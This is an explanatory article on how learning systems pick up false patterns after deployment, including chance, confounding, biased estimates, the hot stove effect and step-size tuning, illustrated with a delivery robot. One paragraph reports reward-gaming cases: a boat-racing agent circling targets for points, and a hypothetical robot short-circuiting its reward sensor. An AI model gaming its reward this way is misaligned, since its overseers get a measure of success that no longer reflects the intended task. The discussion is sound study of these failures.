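# Learning after deployment in uncertain environments: false patterns and the cost of avoiding them

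## What it means for a system to keep learning in use

Learning after deployment means changing a system's behaviour based on experience it gathers while doing its real job. Developers train most machine-learning systems on collected data or in a simulator, then freeze them before putting them to use. A system that keeps learning can adjust when conditions differ from what its developers planned for. But it can also learn false rules, because the outcomes it learns from depend partly on luck and its sensors cover only part of each situation. The challenge is to adjust without learning false rules, or at least to know what must be given up to avoid them.

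### The learning loop

Take a delivery robot in an office building that can reach the far wing by corridor A or corridor B. Corridor A is clear on 80% of trips and corridor B on 70%, but the robot starts without those figures. On each trip it reads its sensors, picks a corridor and records a reward, the number that tells a learner how well things went: 1 for a completed delivery, 0 for a failed one. Then it revises its estimate for the corridor it took. A common rule is

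new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate)

where the step size is the fraction of each surprise that goes into the estimate. If the estimate for corridor A is 0.50 and the step size is 0.1, a clear trip raises the estimate to 0.55 and a blocked trip after that lowers it to 0.495. The estimate for corridor B stays where it was, because a trip down A yields no information about B. A robot that always takes whichever corridor looks better may therefore never discover that it has the two the wrong way round, and it has to try the other one now and then.

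A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the system learns a policy by trying actions and favouring those followed by higher reward. The best policy for this robot is to take A every time, and a robot that has settled on B loses one delivery in ten as a result.

Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes, which specify the states the world can be in, the actions open to the learner, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) states the defining assumption that, given the present state and action, nothing earlier helps to predict the next state or the reward. If the choice of corridor also has no effect on the next trip, the problem reduces to its simplest form, a bandit, named after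 slot machines.

Real robots rarely see the whole state. For example, a cleaning crew may be working around the corner of corridor B, where no sensor reaches. When the learner cannot see everything that determines the outcome, the condition is called partial observability. Treating the entire history of observations as the state restores the Markov assumption in theory, but Gazi and colleagues point out that this state may be too large to use.

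Sample efficiency is how few trials a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. It matters most where trials are scarce or risky. Gazi and colleagues work on health apps that decide when to send a prompt to someone's phone, and a person who gets too many useless prompts deletes the app. They warn that algorithms with good long-run guarantees can still perform very poorly early on, when they have little data.

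In reinforcement learning, "online" means learning while acting, but "online learning" is also the name of a branch of theory about sequential prediction, in which an algorithm repeatedly predicts, sees the outcome and updates. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, uses the term in this second sense. The theory does not assume that the data are random, and an adversary may even have chosen them. It therefore measures performance by regret, the gap between the algorithm's total loss and that of a comparator, such as the best single choice in hindsight. The theory supplies useful tools for the corridor problem, but its guarantees concern regret, and low regret does not mean that the learner has found out why a corridor gets blocked.

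### What an update changes

A neural network can store what it learns from experience in its weights, the numerical connection strengths that determine how it responds to inputs. Changing the weights is the most thorough kind of update, but its effects are the hardest to contain because the network's other abilities depend on the same weights. New training can erase old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) add in *Learning on the Job* that weight updates require training infrastructure and that each one needs a new round of evaluation and safety checks.

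A system can also store what it learns in a memory that it consults, while its weights stay fixed. Chatbots that seem to remember a user generally work this way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the company freezes the model at release and keeps notes in a separate database. Tablan and colleagues tested a version in which the model wrote a short rule after each conversation with a simulated bank customer, in the form "when this, then that", and could look the rule up later. One model's success rate rose from 6.4% to 10.3% when it was told only whether it had succeeded or failed, and to 17.0% when it was given the correct solution after each failure. Each condition ran only once, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

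An advantage of a written rule is that people can read and delete it, but it can still be false, and it takes effect as soon as the system retrieves it. To guard against this, Tablan and colleagues did not let the model save anything in mid-conversation, and after a failure without a correction, they let it record only what to avoid. They also gave it perfectly reliable verdicts, but they acknowledge that feedback in real use arrives late, goes missing or is wrong.

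Periodic retraining is slower. Developers collect the logs, train a new version away from the live system, test it and swap it in. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends this route for robots whose weights are to change, with version control and regression testing (re-running old tests to check that nothing has broken). A new version goes out only after it passes tests on new tasks, existing tasks and safety limits together. HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk, has gone through several such rounds, first with sedentary adults in the American Midwest and later with people who had high blood pressure or obesity. Gazi and colleagues describe learning within and between deployments as parts of one process, and the two can run side by side.

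The practical difference between these arrangements is how soon a false lesson affects the robot's behavior. If the robot adjusts its weights after every trip, a mistaken conclusion can affect the next delivery. Under periodic retraining, the robot's experience is stored in a log, and somebody tests the retrained policy before the robot uses it, although the test may miss the error.

### Three sources of false lessons

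A spurious pattern is a link between an action or cue and an outcome that holds in the data the system has seen but does not reflect how the world works. The corridor robot can learn one because of chance, confounding, or a badly measured reward.

Chance alone can produce a false pattern, without any hidden cause. After one trip down each corridor, there is a 14% probability that A, the better corridor, was blocked and B was clear, which makes A look hopeless and B look perfect. After ten trips each, B has the better record about 22% of the time. The figure rises at first because ties become rarer, but after a hundred trips each it falls to about 4%.

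A learner that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick options it has overestimated, because luck may have pushed that estimate to the top. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), a theoretical study of learning from recorded data, calls the resulting part of a policy's shortfall spurious correlation. The paper distinguishes this from intrinsic uncertainty, which comes from how little the records reveal about the best action and which no algorithm can eliminate.

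Confounding occurs when an unseen factor, called a confounder, influences both the action or cue and the outcome. Suppose both corridors are busier by day. Corridor A is clear on 70% of day trips and 90% of night trips, and corridor B on 60% and 80%, which gives the familiar averages of 80% and 70% if trips divide evenly between day and night. If the dispatch schedule sends the robot down A by day and B by night, and the robot keeps no record of the hour, its figures will settle at 70% for A and 80% for B. It will wrongly conclude that B is clear more often, even though every log entry is correct and A is clear more often both by day and by night. More trips on the same schedule would only make that conclusion look more secure.

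If the reward is badly measured, the entries themselves are wrong. Suppose the robot counts a delivery as complete when its tray is empty, and the parcel falls off on half of the blocked trips in corridor B as the robot turns round. The recorded success rate for B is then 85%, above A's 80%. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) collects cases of this type. In one, a program trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for points and lost every race. In a hypothetical case, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

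They also proved that the problem has no general solution. For any world in which the sensor reports the true reward, one can construct a mirror world in which the true reward is one minus the reading and the sensor inverts it. Both worlds produce identical data, so any improvement a policy makes in one is matched by an equal loss in the other. If the true reward and the sensor fault can take any form, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy possible. The designers therefore have to know something in advance, for example that the reward readings are correct in certain places. For the delivery robot, it would be enough for a person to confirm receipt of some of the parcels.

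Of the three, only chance shrinks with more data of the same sort. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (*On Training in Imagination*, 2026) proved a version of this for REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly from rewards. Reward noise that averages to zero leaves the expected update unchanged and adds scatter that declines with the number of trial runs, but no amount of averaging removes a systematic bias that tilts the update. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds similarly that errors in an automatic checker slow language-model training without changing where it ends, as long as the reward retains more signal than error. When half the signal is left, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

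Experiments do not always confirm this encouraging result. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports accuracy 8–10% lower after training on noisy data than on clean data. One likely reason is that a wrong answer key stays wrong every time the model attempts the question. Such errors may look random across the whole dataset, but on any one question the error is a bias that repetition reinforces. Whether noise averages out depends on whether it is drawn afresh on each trial, which people running a deployed system often cannot tell.

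### Continued learning or a fixed policy

In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make the fullest recent case for letting a system learn in use despite these hazards. They observe that the field's best-known successes, including the Go program AlphaGo, trained first and then played with a fixed policy. That worked because the games stayed the same or the deployment was short. They argue that most real settings are too complex for any finite training phase to cover, and that these settings keep changing in four ways.

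The system's actions change its surroundings. If the robot always takes corridor A, for example, staff may start parking trolleys in corridor B. Conditions also change for reasons unrelated to the system's choices, as seasons pass and wheels wear down. The goals can change too, for instance if the building's managers decide that quiet matters more than speed. The system also meets situations that never occurred in training, such as a flooded floor.

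Behdin and colleagues argue that systems should keep learning in what they call measurable deployment, where a system cannot reach an optimal policy with the resources it has but still receives a reward signal that its operators can trust. They say a system that stops learning under these conditions loses performance and gains nothing in return. Their claim does not cover cases such as a checkers program that has provably solved the game, because it has nothing left to learn. As evidence that continued learning works, they point to commercial systems at Cursor, which makes a code editor, and the ride-hailing company Lyft.

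In their own small experiment, a simulated motor has to swing a rod upright and hold it there, and in one version the joint gradually rusts. A learner that updates throughout a run of 250,000 steps is compared with frozen copies of its policy, taken every 30,000 steps. The later copies do as well as the learner when there is no rust, but the copies fall behind when the joint rusts, because the extra friction calls for stronger pushes than they ever learned. This result holds across 30 runs. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can become outdated, but it hardly tests whether a learner picks up false patterns, because the simulated reward is accurate and arrives at every step.

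The case for fixed policies is that developers can test them at length before release, catalogue their failures and put bounds on their performance, and the policy they tested is the one that runs. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that learned continuously might behave differently for different users, which Goodhart considers a problem for both security and consistency. Transformer notes that if a chatbot updated on every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily train it to be racist, and well-meaning users might in time erase what its developers had taught it.

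Behdin and colleagues answer the safety objection by arguing that a fixed policy is no safer in a changing world, because it either degrades or needs people to retrain it, and both carry risks. They accept that periodic retraining is also a form of learning, but object that it depends on humans to notice when an update is due. For systems that learn continuously, they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy to switch to if the learner misbehaves.

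The reply is right that a test result loses value as the world changes. But this shows only that the system will eventually need some update, not that any particular update will improve it. For example, a robot that stops using corridor A after ten unlucky trips has adapted, but it performs worse than a robot that never learned anything.

Requiring a trustworthy reward does not solve the problem either. It only assumes that bad measurement is absent, which is a strong assumption. Behdin and colleagues count click-through rates among the reliable signals, yet a company can count clicks perfectly and still reward something its users would not want, much as in the boat race. Chance and confounding remain even if the reward is flawless, as with the robot on the day-and-night schedule, which had a perfect reward sensor.

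Faster change in the environment gives a system more reason to keep learning, but it also makes each lesson less reliable. More trials under the same odds make the robot less likely to mistake chance for a pattern. If the odds keep changing, old trips stop being evidence about the present, and the robot may never get its hundred comparable trips down each corridor.

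## How chance outcomes turn into lasting false beliefs

After five trips down each corridor, corridor B, the worse one, has the better record about 23% of the time. The two tie about 27% of the time, and corridor A leads the other 50%. If the robot takes the corridor with the better record and flips a coin when they tie, it takes the wrong one 36% of the time. This does little harm if later trips correct the mistake. Whether they do depends on the rule the robot uses to choose from its records, and some sensible-looking rules can preserve the effect of a lucky or unlucky start indefinitely.

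### Why the best-looking option is usually overrated

Each record is a fair estimate by itself. If the robot repeated its five trips through each corridor many times, A's record would average 80% and B's 70%. But because luck helps decide which record is better, the better of the two would average 86%, higher than the true rate of either corridor. The corridor the robot picks will be clear on only 76% of later trips, averaged over all possible results of the first trips. The gap between the best record and later results widens with more options. Among ten corridors that are all clear 70% of the time, the best record after five trips through each would average 97%.

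The expected value of the highest of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the highest of their expected values, and usually larger. Researchers call this maximization bias. For a simple task with k actions, n episodes and rewards with standard deviation σ, *ADDQ* (2025) shows that the overestimate is at least of the order of σ√(k log k)/√n. Halving the bias therefore takes about four times as many episodes.

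In tasks with several steps, value-based learning passes the error on. Methods of this type learn a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, the total reward to expect after taking that action in that state. The best-known method, Q-learning, updates it like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the step size, r is the reward, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. This is the robot's earlier update rule, except that the target now includes the highest estimate in the next state, which is the number that luck inflates.

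Suppose the robot starts in a mail room, where it can walk to the junction of corridors A and B or take a lift that works 83% of the time. The lift is the better choice, because neither corridor works more than 80% of the time. But if the robot values the junction by the better of its two five-trip records, it will value it at 86% on average, and walk. A lucky streak in one corridor can thus lead the robot to the wrong choice before it reaches either corridor. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) explains that the bias also builds up over time, because the rule takes a maximum again at every update.

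Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning, from 2010, keeps two sets of estimates, using one to pick the action and the other to estimate its value. For the robot, this means keeping two separate logs of five trips per corridor. If B comes out ahead in one log by luck, the other log is unaffected, so its figure for B is unbiased. Averaged over all possible logs, the junction's estimated value is 76%. This is correct for a robot that picks corridors this way, but it is below the 80% that the junction would be worth to a robot that knew the rates, so the method replaces an overestimate with an underestimate. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) lists several later attempts to reduce one bias without creating the other, including methods that average many estimates.

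The problem also occurs outside games of chance. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, found large overestimates in a neural network trained on Atari video games, and showed that they can arise even when outcomes are not random. A network that is still learning makes errors in its estimates, and taking the highest estimate favors those that are too high. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the action and an older copy to estimate its value. This led to better play, but *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes it as only a partial fix. A likely reason is that the two networks are not independent, so the older copy may share the current network's mistakes.

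### What a lucky estimate costs

An inflated estimate matters only if it changes what the robot does. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang work out how much performance is lost when a policy comes from a fixed set of records. Their formula covers tasks with many steps, but for a single choice between corridors it reduces to this:

shortfall = (estimate − truth, for the chosen corridor) + (truth − estimate, for the best corridor) + (estimate for the best corridor − estimate for the chosen one)

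The first two parts are the spurious correlation and intrinsic uncertainty introduced earlier, and the third is optimization error. Suppose that A was clear on three of its five trips and B on four. The robot picks B and makes 0.10 fewer deliveries per trip than it would with A. Spurious correlation contributes 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, intrinsic uncertainty contributes 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, and optimization error contributes 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. Optimization error is never positive for a robot that takes the corridor with the highest estimate.

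The best corridor is A whatever the log contains, so errors in A's estimate cancel out over many possible logs and intrinsic uncertainty averages zero. Spurious correlation averages above zero because the chosen corridor changes with the log, and the robot is more likely to choose a corridor when the log makes it look better than it is. After five trips through each corridor, spurious correlation averages about 0.10 and optimization error about −0.06, which leaves an average loss of 0.04 deliveries per trip.

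Jin and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bandit in which some actions appear in the records more often than others. When each reward carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 trials has a standard error of 0.1, while a single trial has a standard error of 1. An action that appears once can therefore look far better than it is, and a learner that takes the highest average may choose it only because it was tried so rarely. Such a learner would have the robot take a corridor that was clear on its only recorded trip over one that was clear on 80 of 100 trips. Logs from real deployments are usually uneven like this, because people rarely try every option equally often.

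### Penalizing thin evidence

Jin and colleagues analyze a remedy called pessimism. The learner subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated value, in proportion to how uncertain the estimate is, and then takes the action with the highest result. The penalties have to be large enough to cover the estimation errors for all actions and states at once, with a chosen probability such as 90%.

When the penalty is large enough, no estimate exceeds the true value, so spurious correlation no longer adds to the shortfall. The remaining shortfall is at most twice the penalty on the best action or, in a longer task, twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. The result therefore depends only on how well the records cover good behavior, not on how many bad actions they barely cover. If the records cover the best policy's path well, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over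 the square root of the number of recorded runs.

The penalty in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) is about √(1.5/n) for a corridor with n recorded trips, given two corridors and a 10% risk of overrating either. Suppose the log holds 100 trips down A, of which 80 were clear, and one clear trip down B. The penalty of 0.12 for A lowers its score from 0.80 to 0.68, and the penalty of 1.22 for B lowers its score from 1.00 to −0.22, so the robot correctly takes A.

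The proof by Jin and colleagues requires that the recorded outcomes depend only on the recorded states and actions, so it covers errors due to chance but not errors due to confounders.

A neural network may never see the same situation twice, so it can't rely on counting trips. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) presents a practical version called SCORE, which trains several value networks on the same records and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. The networks should give more similar values where records are plentiful than where they are thin. SCORE subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of their outputs from the value each network learns to predict, so uncertainty about later steps also lowers the value of earlier ones.

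Disagreement between newly created networks is not a reliable sign of uncertainty. SCORE therefore adds a second penalty early in training, an imitation term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, and gradually removes it as the networks improve. When Deng and colleagues left out this term on one narrow dataset, the uncertainty estimates rose sharply and then fluctuated between very large values. With the term, they rose, levelled off and slowly declined.

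SCORE had better overall scores than eight earlier methods on 15 sets of recorded data from three simulated walking and running robots. It trained about three times as fast as the closest competitor that also used disagreement among networks. The gains were clearest on records of poor or middling behavior, where good results are often lucky. This supports the idea that penalizing uncertainty helps in practice, but the theoretical guarantee is harder to transfer. It assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the error, and several networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer, which would make the penalty too small.

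### When the learner chooses its own evidence

All of this applies to a log that someone else has already filled, but a system that learns after deployment fills its own log, and its current beliefs determine which entries it gets. If the robot overrates B, it takes B again, and the blocked trips soon lower its estimate. But if it underrates A, the estimate stays wrong because the robot avoids A.

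Suppose the robot already knows that B is clear 70% of the time. It tries A and gives it up for good once A's average falls below 70%. There is a 20% chance that the first trip is blocked, which is enough to make the robot give up. One clear trip followed by a blocked one has a probability of 16% and gives an average of 50%. Two clear trips followed by a blocked one have a probability of 12.8% and give an average of 67%, which is still too low. The robot therefore has a 49% chance of abandoning the better corridor by the third trip and a 56% chance by the tenth. Most of the risk is in the first few trips because a blocked trip lowers the average more when there are fewer trips to average.

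Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones as well. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that the effect occurs even if a bad impression only makes the learner try the option less often, rather than avoid it completely.

In Denrell's example, an option pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. If the first two trials average +1, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17, because ten more trials dilute the lucky start. If they average −1, the expected final average is −2/3, because one more trial does little to dilute the unlucky start. Across all learners, the final average is −0.141 instead of zero, and 59%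 of learners end up with a negative average. Every learner averages all the results it saw, so the bias comes from letting early results decide how many more trials to make.

Denrell proved that the direction of the bias is the same for any distribution of payoffs, as long as a better first impression always leads to more trials. The result also holds if the learner uses a fixed step size, like the robot in the first example, and starts from a correct estimate. Noisier payoffs make the bias larger. The bias disappears if the learner keeps sampling long enough, but a robot that has stopped using the corridor gets no more samples of it.

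A Bayesian learner can still form false beliefs from chance outcomes, even though it starts with a range of plausible values and gives small samples less weight. Denrell showed that such learners are unbiased on average if the starting range is right, but most of them may still underestimate an option's value. In a simulation with noisy payoffs, 58% ended with a negative belief, although only half of the options they faced were truly below zero. Their errors are small because they give thin evidence little weight, but a learner that acts only on its best guess will still make the wrong choice.

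Other researchers have studied the same trap as a failure of the greedy algorithm, which always takes the option with the highest estimate. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes the classic case, in which the better option fails on its first trial and the other succeeds. The greedy learner then never tries the better option again, because that option's average stays at zero while the other's stays above zero after its one success. For a robot that starts with one trip down each corridor, this is the 14% case from earlier.

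A longer trial period makes this less likely but does not rule it out. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who read all earlier reviews of two products and then buy the one that looks better. Mathematically, they are like a fleet of robots that share one log. The probability that nearly all of them buy the worse product does not shrink to zero as more customers arrive. If that happens, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of customers.

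### Paying to correct an underestimate

The standard remedy for this trap is optimism, which raises an action's estimated value in proportion to the estimate's uncertainty. An action with few trials gets a large bonus, so the learner tries it again, and the bonus shrinks as evidence builds up. The bonus and the penalty can use the same formula with opposite signs, and the following scores use √(1.5/n) for both.

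| The robot's log | Plain record | Pessimistic score | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear on 80 of 100 trips, B clear on its only trip | A 0.80, B 1.00: takes B | A 0.68, B −0.22: takes A | A 0.92, B 2.22: takes B |
| A blocked on its only trip, B clear on 70 of 100 trips | A 0.00, B 0.70: takes B | A −1.22, B 0.58: takes B | A 1.22, B 0.82: takes A |

The pessimistic robot isn't misled by B's lucky trip, but it doesn't correct for A's unlucky one. The optimistic robot goes back to A, but it also investigates B when A was already the right choice. Over time, the pessimistic robot's mistake loses far more deliveries. In the first log, the optimistic robot needs roughly 30 trips before B's score drops below A's. It loses a tenth of a delivery per trip on average, or about three deliveries in total. In the second log, the pessimistic robot loses a tenth of a delivery on every trip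 for as long as it stays in service, which adds up to 100 deliveries in a thousand trips.

Banihashem and colleagues proved that pessimism of any strength leaves customers about as likely to get stuck as if they trusted the plain averages. Optimism helps, but a fixed amount only makes getting stuck less likely. To keep the loss from growing in proportion to the number of choices, optimism has to increase slowly with that number. They also found that if a small share of customers are strongly optimistic, their reviews correct the beliefs of the rest, so not everyone needs to explore. A company with many robots could apply this by sending a few down the corridor they usually avoid and sharing the log with the others.

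Whether optimism or pessimism works better depends on how long the system will be used and what its existing records contain. Sentenac and colleagues compared the two for a learner that starts with old records and then begins to act. Pessimism does better over a short period when the records cover the options unevenly, because it stays close to options that the records show to be good. Optimism does better over a long period. In the worst case, its total loss grows only with the square root of the number of choices made, while the pessimistic learner's loss grows in direct proportion to that number. If the old records cover all options equally, optimism is better however long the system is used.

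Sentenac and colleagues' algorithm switches between the pessimistic and optimistic choices. It makes the pessimistic choice by default and the optimistic one when its exploration budget is positive. The budget grows with each pessimistic choice and with good results from earlier exploration. Sentenac and colleagues proved that the algorithm does nearly as well as the better of the two approaches at any point, even if nobody knows how long the system will run. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (2026) extends the idea to options that share measurable features, so that trying one also gives information about others.

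Continued exploration is not always worthwhile. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) keeps the greedy rule but starts each option with some imaginary successes. The score becomes (successes + α)/(trials + β), where the designer sets α and β. Suppose the robot that knows B's rate gives A five imaginary clear trips. A blocked first trip now lowers A's score only to 5/6, or 83%, so the robot keeps choosing A. The imaginary trips reduce the probability that it has abandoned A by the third trip from 49% to 0.8%, and by the tenth trip from 56% to 7%.

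The imaginary trips delay the rejection of every option, including options that really are bad. Zhou and colleagues showed that as this head start grows, the chance of settling on a wrong option falls exponentially, but the losses from slow rejections rise. When they tuned the head start, the method matched or beat leading exploration algorithms in a wide range of simulations with a limited number of trials. The small remaining chance of a permanent mistake is reasonable for a two-week product test, but much less so for a robot that may run for years.

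A similar trap can arise in language-model training without any unlucky trial. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text games in which a key opens an ordinary chest 80% of the time. A few chests have a changed lock, which only another tool, such as a hammer, will open. After the key fails twice, a player who knows that 5% of locks have changed should put the probability of a changed lock at 57%, which makes the hammer the better choice. The models learned to hedge from the example games. Reinforcement learning then made them more decisive, raising the share of hammer choices after two failures from 56% to 77%.

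When the example games rarely showed the switch to the hammer, the result reversed. None of 90 training runs learned the switch when it appeared in at most one in 232 of these decisions. Training also cut the small probability that the models had given to the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards. The algorithm learned by comparing several attempts at the same problem, and it could learn about the hammer only from a group in which at least one attempt used it and won. Runs with about 35 expected groups of this kind had an even chance of learning the switch, and runs with about 80 learned it nine times in ten.

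Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then gave four or eight times as much training to the models that had failed, and 15 of 20 runs succeeded. The models had started with a low preference for the hammer, which produced too few successes to change that preference. They had not received false information about the hammer.

### Superstition in pigeons and machines

A useless habit can survive for much the same reason as an underestimate. If a learner always performs the habit before a reward arrives, it never observes that the reward would have come anyway. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. Most of the birds developed odd routines. One turned in circles between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into a corner of the cage. Skinner argued that each bird had been rewarded for whatever it happened to be doing when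 the food arrived, and he called the result superstition.

John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated Skinner's experiment in 1971 and observed the pigeons more closely. Just before the food was due, the birds behaved much alike and mostly pecked, whereas accidental rewards should have produced different habits in different birds. To them, the pattern looked more like the natural behavior of a pigeon that expects food, with other activities filling the time when food was not due. Skinner's experiment therefore shows that animals can develop regular behavior around rewards they do not control, but it is weak evidence that chance pairings created the particular movements.

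Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, saw something similar in a game-playing program. In their game Invest, a player hands points to a banker and gets back a larger sum after a delay. They trained the program five times from random starting points. Each time it learned to invest with one banker, run to a far corner of the board, wait there for the payout, and run back to invest again. The corner had no effect on the payout, and waiting next to the banker would have earned more because the program could have reinvested sooner. Some of the trained programs always used the top corner and others the bottom one, which suggests that the choice came from chance events early in training.

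But the run to the corner took about as long as the payout took to arrive, so the program may have used its position on the board to tell when the reward was due. The habit would then be partly useful, much as the pigeons' behavior may have been a response to the timing of the food. The program also showed clear avoidance in the same game. At first it invested with all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. It then learned to avoid them because each investment immediately took away points. It eventually returned only to the banker with the shortest delay, and never to the one with the best returns, who turned 7 points into 15.

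These programs learned from scratch in a simple game, and the researchers inferred the superstition from recordings. In a more controlled experiment, *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, November 2026) trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model. In each round, each copy answered A or B twice. One copy received a reward 90% of the time when it answered B and then A, and 10% of the time otherwise. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies received a small penalty when their first answer was B.

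Before the experiment, the model had learned to answer B and then A. The copies whose rewards depended on their answers kept to this sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds. Their twins used it in 634 rounds and answered A both times in 2,369. The twins could have kept their old habit, since rewards often followed it, but they mostly learned to avoid the cost, which was the only thing they could control. These totals suggest that random rewards need not create a lasting ritual when the learner keeps varying its answers and the rewards don't push it in a consistent direction, though individual copies may have had shorter-lived superstitions.

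Schulz then trained both copies of each pair on a new task. In all eight pairs, the copy whose earlier rewards had depended on its answers learned faster. The same difference appeared in every pair of a second experiment with 16 pairs, where both copies trained on identical answers written in advance and received the same number of rewards. Copies that had no reward training in between learned the new task about as fast as the twins with unrelated rewards. The unrelated rewards had therefore done little damage, but they had not provided the benefit of meaningful ones.

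Schulz suspects that partly random rewards, such as those from an inconsistent grader, would have a weaker effect of the same kind. If so, a system that learns a false lesson from noisy feedback might also need more training to correct it. The evidence so far comes from two small models playing button games, with rewards that either always depended on the answers or never did.

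## How fast to update when noise and change look alike

A robot that can see both corridors on every trip, for example through ceiling cameras, avoids the hot stove effect because it keeps collecting evidence about a corridor it has stopped using. But it still has to decide how much each new outcome should count. It can't tell from a single blocked trip whether corridor A was blocked through bad luck or because something in the building has changed. It should barely lower its estimate in the first case, but change it a lot in the second, because the old records are out of date.

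### The memory of a fixed step size

With a step size of α, the update rule from the first section is the same as

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward

Each update therefore multiplies the weight of every earlier outcome by 1 − α. If α is 0.1, the latest outcome makes up 10% of the estimate, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. The last seven outcomes carry about half the weight and the last 22 about 90%. A plain average instead uses a step size of 1/n on the nth trip. This weights all trips so far equally, so each new trip gets less weight than the previous one did when it arrived.

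Because a fixed step size keeps discarding old evidence, the estimate never settles down, even if the odds never change. Let s be the variance of a single outcome and V the variance of the estimate after the starting value has faded. Each update multiplies the old variance by (1 − α)² and adds α²s from the new outcome. The two effects balance when

V = (1 − α)²V + α²s, which gives V = αs/(2 − α)

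For α = 0.1 this is s/19, the variance of a plain average of 19 outcomes, and the robot's estimate will be no more precise than that even if it makes ten thousand trips.

This is too imprecise to rank the corridors reliably. A single outcome has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in corridor A and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in corridor B, so the two estimates are typically off by 9 and 10.5 percentage points, while the true gap between the corridors is only 10 points. At any given moment, B has about a 24% chance of having the higher estimate. A robot that always follows the higher estimate therefore loses about 24 deliveries per thousand trips for as long as it stays in service.

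With a step size of 0.01, the estimate is as precise as an average of 199 outcomes and misrankings fall to about 1%, but the robot is slower to notice a real change. Suppose builders move into corridor A and its clear rate drops from 80% to 50%. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for A falls below 70% after about four trips on average. With a step size of 0.01, it takes about 41 trips, and the robot loses about eight deliveries before it switches to B. The larger step size causes constant errors, so it is the better choice only if the building changes this much every few hundred trips.

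*Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) extends this analysis to a broader class of learning rules, including some that estimate values over several steps. Its error bound has separate parts for the starting point, the movement of the target, and noise that may be correlated over time. In the corridor example, a larger step size reduces the first two parts and increases the third.

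### Matching the step size to the rate of change

The Kalman filter, which engineers have used since the 1960s to track moving objects from noisy measurements, calculates the step size instead of leaving it to the designer. In its model, the true value shifts before each trial by a random amount with variance v, and each outcome equals the true value plus random noise with variance s. The variance v measures volatility, and s measures stochasticity.

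Suppose the current estimate has an error variance of w. By the next trip the true value has moved, so the error variance has grown to w + v. The new outcome is a second estimate of the same quantity, with an error variance of s. If the robot gives the new outcome a weight of α and the old estimate a weight of 1 − α, the combined error variance is (1 − α)²(w + v) + α²s. This is smallest when

α = (w + v)/(w + v + s)

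So the robot should learn quickly when its estimate is poor compared with a single outcome, and slowly when it is better. After the update, the error variance is (1 − α)(w + v), and the cycle repeats.

If the true value never moves, v is zero. A filter that starts with no information then uses step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which is the plain average. If v is above zero, the step size stops falling once each outcome removes as much uncertainty as the next shift adds, which happens when α(w + v) = v. The formula for α also implies that w + v = αs/(1 − α). Putting the two together gives

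α²/(1 − α) = v/s

The best step size depends only on the ratio of volatility to stochasticity. It is about 0.095 when the ratio is 0.01 and 0.62 when the ratio is 1. When the ratio is small, the best step size is roughly its square root, so quadrupling the volatility about doubles the step size.

For corridor A, a ratio of 0.01 means the clear rate typically shifts by four percentage points from one trip to the next, or by 40 points over a hundred trips. The step size of 0.1 in the running example therefore suits a very unstable building. If the rate shifts by 0.4 points per trip, the right step size is about 0.01.

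Even the right step size does not make the estimate accurate. The estimate's steady error variance is αs, which in the unstable building means a typical error of 12 points, more than the original difference between the two corridors. More experience will not reduce this error. The calculation is approximate for a corridor that is either clear or blocked, because the filter assumes bell-shaped noise and a value that can drift without limit.

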